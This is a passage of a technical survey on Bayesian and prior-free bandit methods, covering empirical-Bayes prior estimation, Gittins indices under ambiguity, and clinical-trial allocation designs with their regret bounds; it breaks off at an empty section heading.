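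Kveton and colleagues prove more generally that the posterior over priors depends on which arms the policy pulled and what rewards they gave, but not on the rule that chose the arms. A full Bayesian update therefore needs no correction for adaptive choices, provided that the model is right and the records are complete. But if the policy never pulls an arm twice in the same problem, the data can't determine the variance of a beta prior.

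### Prior widening

Bastani, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Meta Dynamic Pricing*, studied a seller who prices many related products one after another. Each product's demand depends on its price through unknown coefficients, drawn from a normal prior that all the products share. The seller prices the first products by Thompson sampling with a deliberately wide prior, then estimates the shared prior from the data on those products and uses the estimate for later ones.

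If the seller knows the prior's covariance and estimates only its mean, they can safely use the estimate without adjusting it. For a fixed number of coefficients, the extra loss compared with knowing the prior grows only as √(NT) over N products with T pricing periods each, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof compares two sellers who start with different prior means and make the same first few pulls. Slightly different noise in those pulls can bring both to the same posterior, after which they behave identically.

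The blood-pressure example shows why only a small difference in noise is needed. With a prior variance of 10 and a noise variance of 100, an error of 1 mmHg in the prior mean has the same effect on the posterior as a change of 10 mmHg in the patients' summed responses. After ten patients, noise alone gives that sum a standard deviation of about 32 mmHg, so the error has a small effect compared with the noise.

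The observed rewards cannot correct an error in the prior variance, because the posterior variance of a normal arm does not depend on their values. If the estimated variance is too small, the policy explores too little, and Thompson sampling may fail to find the best price for some products. Bastani and colleagues therefore widen the prior by adding an amount to every variance in the estimated covariance. After i products, this amount is of order √(ln(NT)/i), about the size of the estimation error, so it shrinks as data accumulate. In their simulations and on real car-loan data, widening the prior often did significantly better than using the estimated covariance directly.

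The same idea would help the hospital whose 50 treatments gave an estimated variance of zero. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.035. If the hospital adds it to the estimated variance, α + β becomes about 6 and the prior is close to Beta(3, 3), whose index at γ = 0.9 is 0.601. The policy then tries a new treatment when the established one works for 55 per cent of patients, and so collects data that can correct the prior.

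Bastani and colleagues estimate the covariance from only the initial pricing periods of each product, in which the seller alternates between the highest and lowest prices. The estimator requires data that are independent across products, and later data are not, because the learned prior influences all later prices. Their guarantee is also much weaker when the covariance is unknown. It improves on ignoring the common prior only after a number of products that grows like T², where T is the number of pricing periods per product. With 300 periods, T² is 90,000.

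*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends the proof and the widening to problems in which each choice also affects the situation the decision-maker faces next. There too, more tasks are needed before the guarantee improves on ignoring the common prior if the covariance is unknown. The number of tasks is multiplied by the square of the number of episodes in each task.

*Empirical Bayesian Multi-Bandit Learning* (Jiang and Zhu, 2025) estimates the prior covariance while many bandit problems run in parallel. The method sets small estimated covariances to zero, because noise could easily have produced them, and continually updates the rest. It does not subtract the sampling error in each problem's estimated coefficients, so it tends to overstate the prior variance when problems are short. Overstating the variance is usually safer than understating it.

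In simulations with ten problems of five arms each, their methods had much lower regret than methods that treated the problems separately. Their methods also had low regret in a problem that received only a tenth as many users as the others. They prove regret bounds for fixed true coefficients, in which the added regret from learning the common mean grows only logarithmically with the number of problems. But the proofs use an error bound that assumes the covariance is known, so the regret bounds do not account for the error from estimating it.

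### When the new problem comes from another population

If the old problems were drawn from Q and the new one is drawn from Q′, the distance from the estimated prior to Q′ can be as large as the estimation error plus TV(Q, Q′). More records reduce only the estimation error. A hospital that estimated its prior from treatments for mild cases may therefore have a precise estimate that is wrong for severe ones.

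*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) examines a simpler kind of transfer, in which the arms are the same but the setting has changed. In its example, a farmer chooses between fertiliser strategies using yields from a different plot. The farmer does not know what policy produced the old records, but assumes that each strategy's mean yield differs between the two plots by at most L.

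The algorithm is a confidence-bound rule that adds L to each arm's old mean before combining the old rewards with the new ones. Old records can then help to rule out an inferior arm if its old mean plus L is below the new mean of the best arm. Without a known limit on how far the means may have moved, an algorithm that must keep regret nearly logarithmic however much the setting has changed can't use old records to improve on the usual long-run regret rate.

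The tolerance matters most for the best arm, because an old mean that is too low can make the algorithm stop choosing that arm. Prevost and colleagues simulated four arms with new means of 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35, a tolerance of 0.05 and 500 old rewards per arm. They varied only the old mean of the best arm.

| Old mean of the best arm | Old mean plus tolerance | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Logarithmic, with the best guarantee |
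| 0.49 | 0.54 | Logarithmic, with a weaker guarantee |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | Linear |

In the last case, the adjusted old mean was below the second-best arm's true mean of 0.5, and the algorithm pulled that arm almost every time.

Records from an adaptive policy saved less exploration than records spread equally across the arms. An adaptive policy rarely pulls arms that look poor, so it leaves few records that could help rule them out. But when the best arm in the new setting had looked poor in the old one, having few records of it also limited the damage, because those records were misleading.

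### Guarantees for a plug-in Gittins policy

For independent arms, the Gittins index policy is optimal under the estimated prior, so the earlier bound for Bayes-optimal policies applies. If the estimate is within total variation distance ε of the distribution that the new arms follow, the policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) in expected discounted reward. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 successes. For independent beta priors, the estimation theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues implies that the bound goes to zero as the number of exploratory problems grows, if the population stays the same.

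In *Empirical Gittins index strategies with ε-explorations for multi-armed bandit problems* (2023), Li, Li and Wu proved a related result for arms that change state according to unknown probabilities when pulled. Their rule usually pulls the arm with the highest estimated index but sometimes explores. The estimated indices converge to the true ones, and the rule's expected discounted reward converges to that of the Gittins policy with known probabilities.

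A success-or-failure arm with a beta prior also changes state at each pull, but its counts only go up, so it never returns to an earlier state. To learn how often a Beta(1, 1) arm moves to Beta(2, 1), the hospital has to observe the first result of many treatments, rather than more results from one treatment. This again means collecting data across problems.

While the estimate is still uncertain, the plug-in policy is generally not optimal, even for the next problem alone, because uncertainty about the prior links the arms and the index doesn't account for that link. The policy also leaves out the value of what a pull would teach the hospital about the prior for later problems. If the hospital relies only on its own records, it may stop trying new treatments and never improve its estimate. It can prevent this by setting aside about N^(2/3) of its first N problems for exploration, spread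 over time. If the population doesn't change and the beta family is right, the hospital's average loss per problem then goes to zero as N grows.

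## Planning against a set of priors

A hospital whose records fit several priors about equally well does not have to pick one of them or average them with a hyperprior. It can keep them all and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. For a set 𝒫 of priors, the multiple-priors criterion tells the decision-maker to choose the policy π that maximises

min V(π, P) over all P in 𝒫,

where V(π, P) is again the expected total reward of π when truths follow P. Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, and keep the word risk for uncertainty with known probabilities. They often picture the minimum as the move of an imagined opponent, called nature, who picks the prior that is worst for the chosen policy. If 𝒫 contains only one prior, the criterion is the ordinary Bayesian one.

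### One new treatment and two candidate priors

Suppose an established treatment works for half of patients, γ is 0.9, and the doctor considers both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 3) plausible for a new treatment. After s successes in n pulls, the two priors give the next success a probability of (1+s)/(2+n) and (1+s)/(4+n). The second is lower after every possible history, and a success is never worse for the doctor than a failure, so Beta(1, 3) is always the worst case. The doctor therefore behaves as if it were her only prior. Under Beta(1, 3), the new treatment's index is 0.380, which is below 0.5, so she never tries it and her expected discounted total is 5. If Beta(1, 1) is correct, the best policy averages about 5.84.

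The same reasoning works for several success-or-failure arms if each arm's set contains a prior that is the most pessimistic after every history. The problem then reduces to an ordinary bandit with those priors, and the Gittins index is optimal.

### When nature chooses

Many sets have no such prior. For example, suppose two patients are to be treated, with no discounting. An established treatment works for 54 per cent of patients, and a new treatment has a prior of either Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, or Beta(11, 9). The uniform prior gives the new treatment a lower chance of success on the first patient, 0.5 against 0.55. After a success with the new treatment, the order reverses, because the uniform prior's mean rises to 0.667 and the other's only to 0.571.

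The doctor considers trying the new treatment and continuing it only if it succeeds. The plan's value depends on whether nature must commit to one prior at the start or may choose again after seeing the first result.

| Nature's choice | Expected successes from the plan | Established rate at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) throughout | 1.103 | 0.556 |
| Beta(11, 9) throughout | 1.107 | 0.558 |
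| Beta(1, 1) first, then Beta(11, 9) | 1.056 | 0.524 |

Using the established treatment for both patients gives 1.08. The doctor should try the new treatment if nature has to commit to one prior, but not if nature may choose again, even though each prior by itself favours trying it.

Letting nature choose again makes dynamic programming easy, since the doctor can work backwards and take the worst case at each step. Planning is harder when nature must keep its first choice. If the doctor updates each prior by Bayes' rule and then takes a fresh worst case, she may abandon a plan that was best at the start. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an update rule designed to prevent this. For each prior, the rule stores the probability of the results so far and the expected reward from the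 results that did not happen. In the example, after a first success, the stored values for Beta(1, 1) are a probability of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. Under that prior, the plan is still worth 0.27 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.667) = 1.103, the same as before the first patient.

Aryal and colleagues also consider a harder case, in which an unknown mechanism resets the success rates of two arms before every pull, within 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. Past results are therefore not a reliable guide to the next one. The worst-case policy always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4, even if the first arm's success rate stays higher. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed rates would also choose the second arm, so in this example the worst-case criterion protects only against a worse choice of prior.

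### Ambiguity lowers the index, risk usually raises it

In the blood-pressure example, the two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on exploration. For the new drug, with a prior mean of 10 mmHg and a prior variance of 10, the index was 13.53 at γ = 0.99. If the doctor is unsure of the prior mean and describes her doubt with a normal hyperprior whose standard deviation is 3, the prior variance rises from 10 to 19 and the index goes up. If she says only that the prior mean lies between 7 and 13, the worst case is 7 and the index falls to 10.53. She therefore tries the new drug in preference to an established one worth 11 if she uses the hyperprior, but never does if she plans for the worst case.

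Jian Li (2019) proved general results of this kind in *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*. Ambiguity about an arm reduces the incentive to experiment with it, whereas ambiguity about the other arms increases that incentive because it makes the alternatives look worse. Li suggests that ambiguity could explain why people experiment so little with new technologies and consumer products. Li also notes, in the dissertation *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, that adding risk to an unknown arm, unlike adding ambiguity, typically increases the incentive to experiment with it.

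Li also compared the multiple-priors index with the ordinary Gittins indices of the priors in the set. The lowest of these is an upper bound on the multiple-priors index, which can be strictly lower. When it is, there may be no prior in the set under which an ordinary Bayesian would behave the same way. The two-patient example shows how this can happen, since its break-even rate of 0.524 is lower than both 0.556 and 0.558. For priors in a one-dimensional family, Li identified monotonicity conditions under which the index equals the bound. The pair Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 3) is a simple example of this equality.

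### Whether an index rule is still optimal

Li showed that, with one ambiguous arm and one safe arm, the best plan is to use the ambiguous arm until its index falls too low and then switch. Li also generalised the Gittins–Jones theorem to several ambiguous arms. But Kim and Lim (2016) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robust Multiarmed Bandit Problems*. Their decision-maker distrusts her nominal model, and nature can alter its reward distributions to minimise her expected profit. The arms are independent under the nominal model but not under nature's worst-case response, so index policies are not optimal.

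One explanation is that the two results place the ambiguity differently. Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, argue that nature can link otherwise separate arms if it chooses one joint description of them all. They instead give each arm its own ambiguity, so only the shared calendar connects them. In this setting, they derive an optimal index rule for a broad class of preferences, including worst-case ones.

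Separate ambiguity is not enough, as a small example shows. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the first pull of an arm gives no reward but reveals the constant reward that every later pull of that arm will give.

- Arm A has two possible priors. Under the first it pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and under the second it pays 0.6 for certain.
- Arm B has one known prior. It pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0.

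A's index is the highest safe reward at which a decision-maker who plans for the worst case would still test A. It is 0.54, because against a safe arm this good, the worst case is the certain 0.6. B's index is higher, at 1.8/2.8, or 0.643, so an index rule tests B first.

If she tests B first, she keeps it when it pays 1 and otherwise moves to A. Her expected total is lowest if A is the gamble, when it is 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5) = 5.04. If she tests A first, she keeps it when it pays 1, and otherwise tests B and goes back to A if B is worthless. Her expected total is then 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.8) = 5.31 if A is the gamble and 5.51 if A pays 0.6. Testing A first therefore guarantees an expected total of at least 5.31, and the index rule's worst case is about 5 per cent lower. Testing A first is still better if the tests themselves pay.

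The index fails because nature's worst choice for A depends on which other arms are available. If the alternative is a good safe arm, the certain 0.6 is worst because it leaves her almost nothing to gain. If the only fallback is an arm that will probably turn out worthless, the gamble is worst because she may end up with nothing. Under the gamble alone, A's index would be 0.818, which would correctly put it ahead of B. A and B carry no information about each other, unlike arms that share a hyperprior, and are linked only through nature's choice.

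In this example, nature chooses once, only one arm is ambiguous, and a single test settles that ambiguity, so neither joint choice by nature nor the updating rule can be the cause. The example also fits the assumptions of Chen and Urgun's index theorem, and the theorem's dynamic-programming equation gives the totals 5.31 and 5.04, so the theorem cannot hold as stated for worst-case preferences. Their argument relies on the fact that adding a constant to every outcome raises the worst case by that constant. But having B in reserve does not add a constant, because it is worth nothing if A pays 1 and a great deal if A pays 0. Li's generalisation must likewise depend on some further structure, or on another way of evaluating policies, that excludes cases like this one.

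Cohen and Treetanthiploet, in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019), note a tension between the optimism of the Gittins index and confidence-bound rules, which favour uncertain arms, and the pessimism of classical utility theory. They derive an optimal index rule for an ambiguity-averse decision-maker by assuming that the arms are strongly independent and somewhat relaxing the definition of optimality.

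Weber's gambler helps to explain why a relaxation is needed. If the casino sets its charges by the worst-case indices, a gambler who follows the index can still break even in the worst case, and for any given results on the arms he still pays the highest possible discounted charges. The original proof then concludes that he also collects the highest rewards, but that step compares two policies under the same probabilities, and the worst-case probabilities may differ between policies. A rule can therefore keep much of the Gittins logic without having the highest worst-case total reward.

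The same difficulty arises whenever nature picks an arm's transition probabilities from a set. Each arm still has a worst-case index, but pulling the arm with the highest index only approximates the optimal policy. Kim and Lim propose such an index for their model and derive bounds on its performance.

### Anderson's experiment

Anderson (2012) tested whether ambiguity aversion explains how people behave in bandit problems. He asked laboratory subjects about six two-armed bandits, eliciting for each a Gittins index and the amount the subject would pay to learn the true mean of the payoffs. In the versions shown on the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application* page, the payoffs are successes or failures and the success rates come from beta distributions, so there is a correct prior for computing the optimal answers.

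The subjects' indices were significantly lower than optimal, and their willingness to pay for information was significantly higher. This combination is consistent with ambiguity aversion, here a dislike of not knowing an arm's average quality, because buying the information removes the uncertainty, while experimenting requires tolerating it. Someone who failed to see the value of information would be unlikely to overpay for it. Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, reports that risk aversion, random error and an excessive preference for immediate rewards do not fit these results. But ambiguity aversion predicts that errors vary with small changes in the prior's mean and variance, and the subjects' errors varied only with the length of the problem. Anderson therefore thinks that the subjects' use of mental shortcuts to solve a hard planning problem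 also played a part.

The multiple-priors criterion does not always predict this combination either. The doctor who considers both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 3) has a low index for the new treatment, but learning its true rate is worth only 0.16 discounted successes to her. It is worth about 0.41 to a doctor with just the uniform prior. Under the pessimistic prior, the true rate is probably low, and learning that would not change what the first doctor does. Li's dissertation shows more generally that the value of information can rise or fall as ambiguity aversion increases.

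### Does pessimism prevent its own correction?

Data can reduce the ambiguity between priors. The means under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 3) start at 0.5 and 0.25, and if the new treatment succeeds 12 times in 20, they become 0.591 and 0.542. But the worst-case doctor, like the one who held Beta(1, 3) alone, never collects those data. Adding priors to the set to be more careful makes this worse, because each one can lower the worst case but never raise it. If she admits every possible prior, the set includes one under which the new treatment never works, so she will not try it however good it is.

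Even plentiful data may not help if the set of priors is too large. Suppose the set contains Beta(k, 3k) for every k > 0, so the planner is sure that the prior mean is 0.25 but not how much weight to give it. After any number of successes, some prior in the set has so many pseudo-counts that its mean has hardly moved, so the worst-case posterior mean stays at 0.25.

Outside information can also discourage exploration. In *Robust Bandit*, Pourbabaee finds that the belief needed to justify exploring an ambiguous arm rises with ambiguity aversion, and rises further when an unambiguous source of information about that arm is added. But in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) find that ambiguity can either lengthen or shorten learning. Their decision-maker gathers information before she acts, so she can learn without using an option she distrusts.

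Defenders of the criterion can answer that the loss from under-exploration is acceptable when the untried option may be disastrous. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss with two arms whose success rates are 0.7 and 0.3, in unknown order. In a risky world, the better arm also has some chance of a reward of −1,000. Their worst-case agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agent it competes with does. Both choose greedily. The table gives median regret.

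| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's probability of a risky world | Bayesian agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With the wrong prior, the Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, against 4 per cent for the worst-case agent. In the mostly safe worlds, though, the worst-case agent almost never used the better arm, since its regret of 39.6 amounts to 99 pulls of the worse arm at a regret of 0.4 each. The comparison also relies on a prior that is wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred and on losses a thousand times as large as an ordinary reward.

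Kim and Lim tested their robust index on a lower-stakes problem, Bayesian web-page design, in which the assumed model was wrong. The robust index outperformed the ordinary Gittins index, and its results varied substantially less. Moderate pessimism can therefore improve results even without traps, at least when the worst case is restricted to models near a reasonable nominal one.

Another approach is to shrink the set as evidence comes in. In the models of Marinacci and of Epstein and Schneider, ambiguity fades through statistical learning, although *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* constructs a model in which it need not fade. Epstein and Schneider let the decision-maker reject priors that the data have made implausible. Heyen (2014) shows that someone who expects to discard her pessimistic priors later may prefer a bet with unknown odds to the same bet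 with known odds, which contradicts the ambiguity aversion the model is meant to capture. Rejecting priors about an arm also requires data on that arm, so this approach doesn't help with a treatment nobody tries.

Planning for the worst-case regret instead of the worst-case reward gives a doctor more reason to explore. When the established treatment has a success rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, never trying the new treatment has a regret of 5 if the new one always works. Trying it until its first failure has a regret of at most about 2.0, whatever its success rate. A doctor who wants to limit her worst-case regret therefore experiments even if she allows for every possible prior, because regret includes the reward she misses by being too cautious.

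The decision-maker can also keep several priors without planning for the worst case. *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (Finan and Pouzo, 2021) turns each source of prior information, such as an earlier experiment or an expert's opinion, into a separate Bayesian model and weights the models by their posterior probabilities. Sources that do not apply to the new setting then lose influence as results come in. If the doctor gives Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 3) equal weight at the start, the new treatment has a 0.375 chance of success on the first patient and, if the first succeeds, a 0.578 chance on the second. Continuing only after a first success gives a lower bound of 0.531 on the treatment's index, so she tries it, while the worst-case doctor never does.

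## A two-treatment clinical trial: the Bayes-optimal design against rules that need no prior

A doctor who cannot choose a prior, or a set of priors, can use a rule that relies only on the patients' results. Suppose 148 patients arrive one at a time, and each receives either a standard treatment (the control) or a new one. The doctor sees each result before the next patient arrives. The control works for 30 per cent of patients and the new treatment for 50 per cent, but she doesn't know this. Giving everyone the new treatment would yield 74 successes on average.

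Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated this trial 10,000 times under each of several designs. They chose the number of patients so that an ordinary randomised trial would have at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### The designs

Equal randomisation gives each patient either treatment with probability one half, regardless of earlier results. The Bayes-optimal design starts from uniform priors and maximises the expected number of successes among the 148 patients. Computing it by dynamic programming involves about 21 million states.

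Villar and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the Gittins rule, which gives an untried treatment an index of 0.870 at any point in the trial. They also tested the fixed-horizon index, whose value for an untried treatment is 0.856 with 80 patients left, 0.811 with 40 and 0.5 with one.

Their version of Thompson sampling is more cautious than the original. At patient t, it raises each treatment's posterior probability of being best to the power t/(2H), then rescales these values to sum to 1. If the new treatment has a 0.9 probability of being better, the last patient (t = H) receives it with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9. Their upper-confidence rule adds a margin, explained below, to each treatment's posterior mean.

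### Successes during the trial and conclusions at the end

In the table, power is the chance that the final test finds the new treatment better. The type I error is the chance that it does so when both treatments work for 30 per cent of patients.

| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power | Type I error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% | 5.2% |
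| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% | 6.6% |
| Upper confidence bound | 72% | 66.0 | 80% | 6.2% |
| Highest posterior mean | 78% | 67.8 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% | 5.3% |
| Fixed-horizon index | 88% | 70.7 | 28% | 4.8% |

The last three rows use a test with its cut-off adjusted to keep the type I error near 5 per cent, and the other rows use a standard test. Villar and colleagues did not include the exact Bayes-optimal design, but Jacko calculated that, at the same success rates, its regret is 3.10 successes for 120 patients and 3.48 for 180. The fixed-horizon index lost about 3.3 successes in 148 patients, so it was very close to the optimum.

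The index rules have low power because they give few patients the control. The standard error of the difference in success rates is 0.079 with 74 patients in each group, but 0.112 with 20 on the control and 128 on the new treatment. The Gittins rule almost always found the better treatment during the trial, and stopped using that treatment in only 0.35 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent for the rule that follows the highest posterior mean. It usually gives patients good treatment but produces too little evidence to convince others which treatment is better.

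It also distorts the estimates. Under the Gittins rule, the control's observed success rate averaged 0.228, below its true rate of 0.3, while the new treatment's averaged 0.496. This made the estimated benefit about a third too large. The bias arises because a treatment with poor early results gets no more patients, so its observed rate stays low even if those results were due to chance, whereas a treatment with lucky early results gets more patients and its observed rate falls back toward the true one.

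Villar and colleagues propose the controlled Gittins design for trials with several new treatments. In a trial with K arms, one patient in every K receives the control, and the Gittins index allocates the rest among the new treatments. They tested it with 423 patients, a control and three new treatments. One new treatment worked for 50 per cent of patients, and the control and the other two new treatments worked for 30 per cent. Equal randomisation gave 148 successes and 81 per cent power, and the plain Gittins rule gave 198 successes and 43 per cent power. The controlled version gave 182 successes and 93 per cent power, because it kept a full-sized control group and still concentrated patients on the best new treatment. The design doesn't help with two treatments, since giving every second patient the control would restore equal allocation.

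A smaller trial, meant to represent a rare disease, divided 80 patients among treatments with success rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The Gittins rule produced about six more successes than equal randomisation, but its power was only 0.2 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for equal randomisation. Low power matters less if most people with the disease are in the trial, because few later patients depend on its conclusion. For a common disease, a horizon that counts only the trial's own patients leaves out most of the people who would benefit from that conclusion.

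The index rules also have practical drawbacks. They need each result before the next patient arrives, and their allocation is predictable, so staff who know the results so far can tell which treatment comes next and may let that influence whom they enrol. In 2015 Villar and colleagues reported that nobody had used these bandit models in a real trial. According to Jacko, by 2019 a growing number of trials, mainly in cancer, were using designs based on bandit ideas.

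### Exact regret at fixed success rates

Jacko calculated regret by working backwards through every possible history, which avoids simulation error. The comparison includes no randomised rules except equal randomisation, so it leaves out Thompson sampling. The table gives the expected number of successes lost in a trial of 1,200 patients. The Bayes-optimal design uses uniform priors.

| True success rates | Bayes-optimal | Knowledge gradient | UCB, α = 0.18 | UCB, α = 2 | Equal randomisation |
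|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 4.16 | 2.89 | 4.95 | 28.8 | 120 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 4.92 | 11.1 | 5.85 | 28.7 | 120 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 4.65 | 24.1 | 7.45 | 28.6 | 120 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 2.54 | 37.9 | 6.04 | 28.5 | 120 |

The knowledge gradient beats the Bayes-optimal design in the first row but does far worse in the last. With 120 patients and success rates of 0.1 and 0.3, even the simple rule of always choosing the treatment with the higher posterior mean does slightly better than the Bayes-optimal design, with a regret of 2.37 successes against 2.51. With 1,200 patients and rates of 0.7 and 0.9, its regret is 74.3.

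Much of this difference comes from the uniform prior, which gives an untried treatment a mean success rate of 0.5. When both treatments usually fail, each early failure pushes the current treatment's mean below the other's, so the doctor tries both even under a rule that never looks ahead. When both usually work, a doctor using that rule may start with the worse one, see several successes and never try the other. The Bayes-optimal design does well in all four cases because it averages over the whole range of success rates.

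A simpler design comes fairly close to the Bayes-optimal design in all four cases. It follows the rule of least failures for the first √(4H) patients, about 69 of 1,200, and then chooses the treatment with the higher posterior mean. Its regret ranges from 3.7 to 7.3 successes. In a trial of 60 patients with success rates of 0.7 and 0.9, its regret is slightly lower than the Bayes-optimal design's, at 1.82 compared with 1.85.

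Computing the optimal design is also easier than many researchers believed. Jacko quotes a 2017 estimate that computing it for 3,500 patients would require the world's most powerful supercomputer. With efficient code and 32 gigabytes of memory, Jacko could compute and store the complete design for up to about 1,440 patients, or find just the first decision and the expected total for up to about 4,440. Running times were a few minutes for 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000. These limits apply only to trials of two treatments.

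### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Rules without a prior aim for low regret at every pair of success rates. The Lai–Robbins bound limits how low it can be in the long run, for any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of H at every truth. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, states it in terms of N(H), the number of times that the policy pulls an inferior arm in H pulls:

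lim inf E[N(H)] / ln H ≥ 1/d(p, p*) as H → ∞.

Here p is the inferior arm's success rate and p* is the best arm's. For success-or-failure arms, the divergence is

d(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

A rough argument explains the formula. Suppose the doctor stops using a treatment after n patients because it worked for only 30 per cent of them. A treatment that really works for slightly more than 50 per cent would produce such a poor record with probability about e^(−n·d), where d = d(0.3, 0.5). Dropping that treatment would lose an amount proportional to H. To keep the expected loss, H·e^(−n·d), from growing as a power of H, she needs n to be at least about ln(H)/d.

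At success rates of 0.3 and 0.5, d is 0.082, so the bound gives about 12.2·ln(H) patients on the worse treatment. For H = 148 that is 61 patients, three times as many as the Gittins rule used. For H = 1,200 the formula gives a regret of 17.2 successes, whereas the Bayes-optimal design loses 4.92. Both designs can fall below the formula's values because the bound describes growth as H goes to infinity and is not a minimum for a trial of a given size.

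Regret averaged over a prior grows faster, in proportion to (ln H)², because a continuous prior includes many pairs of treatments with nearly equal success rates, which take a long time to tell apart. Lai proved this rate, and Kaufmann extends the lower bound to more priors. For two treatments with uniform priors, the leading term is (ln H)²/6, or 10.7 successes at H = 3,000. Jacko's exact figure for the Bayes-optimal design is around 5, so this formula is also too high for trials of realistic size.

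### UCB, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB

The standard UCB rule tries each treatment once. At patient t, it then computes

(observed success rate) + √(α·ln(t)/n)

for each treatment, where n is the number of patients who have received it, and chooses the treatment with the higher score. The original version has α = 2. For a fixed n, the chance that the true rate exceeds the score is then at most t⁻⁴, by an inequality that holds for any independent rewards between 0 and 1.

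That generality makes the margin wider than it needs to be for success-or-failure results. If the success rates differ by 0.2, the rule eventually gives the worse treatment to about 2·ln(H)/0.2² = 50·ln(H) patients, which is four times the Lai–Robbins minimum when the rates are 0.3 and 0.5.

Jacko found that α = 0.18 works much better in trials of practical size, but the proofs he cites need α above 1. With α = 0.18, the worse treatment receives about 4.5·ln(H) patients in the long run at these rates, which is below the Lai–Robbins bound. The rule's regret must therefore grow as a power of H at some other pair of success rates.

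KL-UCB replaces the general margin with one based on the divergence d. Its score is the largest q for which

n·d(observed success rate, q) ≤ ln(t) + c·ln(ln(t)),

where c is a constant. This rule matches the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, including the constant.

Bayes-UCB uses a prior to compute its score but does not plan ahead. The score is a high quantile of the posterior, the value that the treatment's success rate exceeds with probability 1/(t·(ln t)^c). If a treatment has worked for 3 of 10 patients and t is 100, the UCB score is 1.26, which is impossible for a success rate. The KL-UCB score is 0.76, and the Bayes-UCB score is 0.66 with a uniform prior and about 0.51 with a Beta(6, 14) prior. These figures leave out the small terms that involve c.

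Kaufmann proves that a slight variant of Bayes-UCB attains the Lai–Robbins bound for any independent priors whose densities are positive over the whole range of possible means. The result covers success-or-failure rewards, normal rewards with known variance and other one-parameter exponential families. The variant requires known limits on the true means that lie strictly inside the possible range, and the proof requires c to be at least 7.

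The proof works because the prior has only a limited effect on the far tail of the posterior. If n pulls give an average reward of x, the posterior probability that the mean exceeds some higher value v lies between

(A/n)·e^(−n·d(x,v)) and B·√n·e^(−n·d(x,v)).

The prior affects only the constants A and B. Setting this probability equal to 1/(t·(ln t)^c) and taking logarithms gives nearly the KL-UCB condition, with extra terms that are small compared with ln(t), so Bayes-UCB behaves like KL-UCB in the long run under any of these priors. When Kaufmann wrote, the same optimality result for Thompson sampling covered only particular priors. The earlier bounds for Thompson sampling with a misspecified prior limit the loss at a given horizon, but not its long-run growth.

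This helps, for example, the doctor with the Beta(1, 3) prior, whose Bayes-optimal policy never tried the new treatment. Bayes-UCB would soon choose that treatment even without its rule of trying every treatment once. If we ignore the term with c, the untried treatment's score is 1 − t^(−1/3), which passes the established treatment's success rate of 0.5 after eight patients.

Under Beta(10, 30), a more concentrated prior with the same mean, the score of an untried treatment reaches 0.5 much later, at about the 1,880th patient. Both priors meet Kaufmann's condition, but in a trial of 148 patients they lead to very different decisions.

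Ideas from the Bayesian solution can also improve rules that need no prior. One change, based on approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy, replaces ln(t) in KL-UCB with roughly ln(t/n), which reduces the margin for treatments that already have many results. Kaufmann proves that this version also attains the bound, and it had lower regret than ordinary KL-UCB in her experiments.

### When real prior knowledge is worth using

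When the doctor has reliable prior knowledge about the treatments, a guarantee of logarithmic regret for all possible success rates has a disadvantage. Suppose an established treatment works for 65 per cent of patients, and the success rates of new treatments of this kind are known to follow a Beta(6, 14) distribution. A new treatment then has less than one chance in a thousand of being better. In a trial of 148 patients, the Bayes-optimal design never tries it.

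KL-UCB cannot use this knowledge. If the new treatment works for 30 per cent of patients, the rule gives it to about 20 of them (ln(148)/d(0.3, 0.65)). That loses about seven of the 96 successes that giving everyone the established treatment would have produced. If the doctor's knowledge were wrong, testing the new treatment on those 20 patients would be useful protection.

### Heavy tails and wrong reward models

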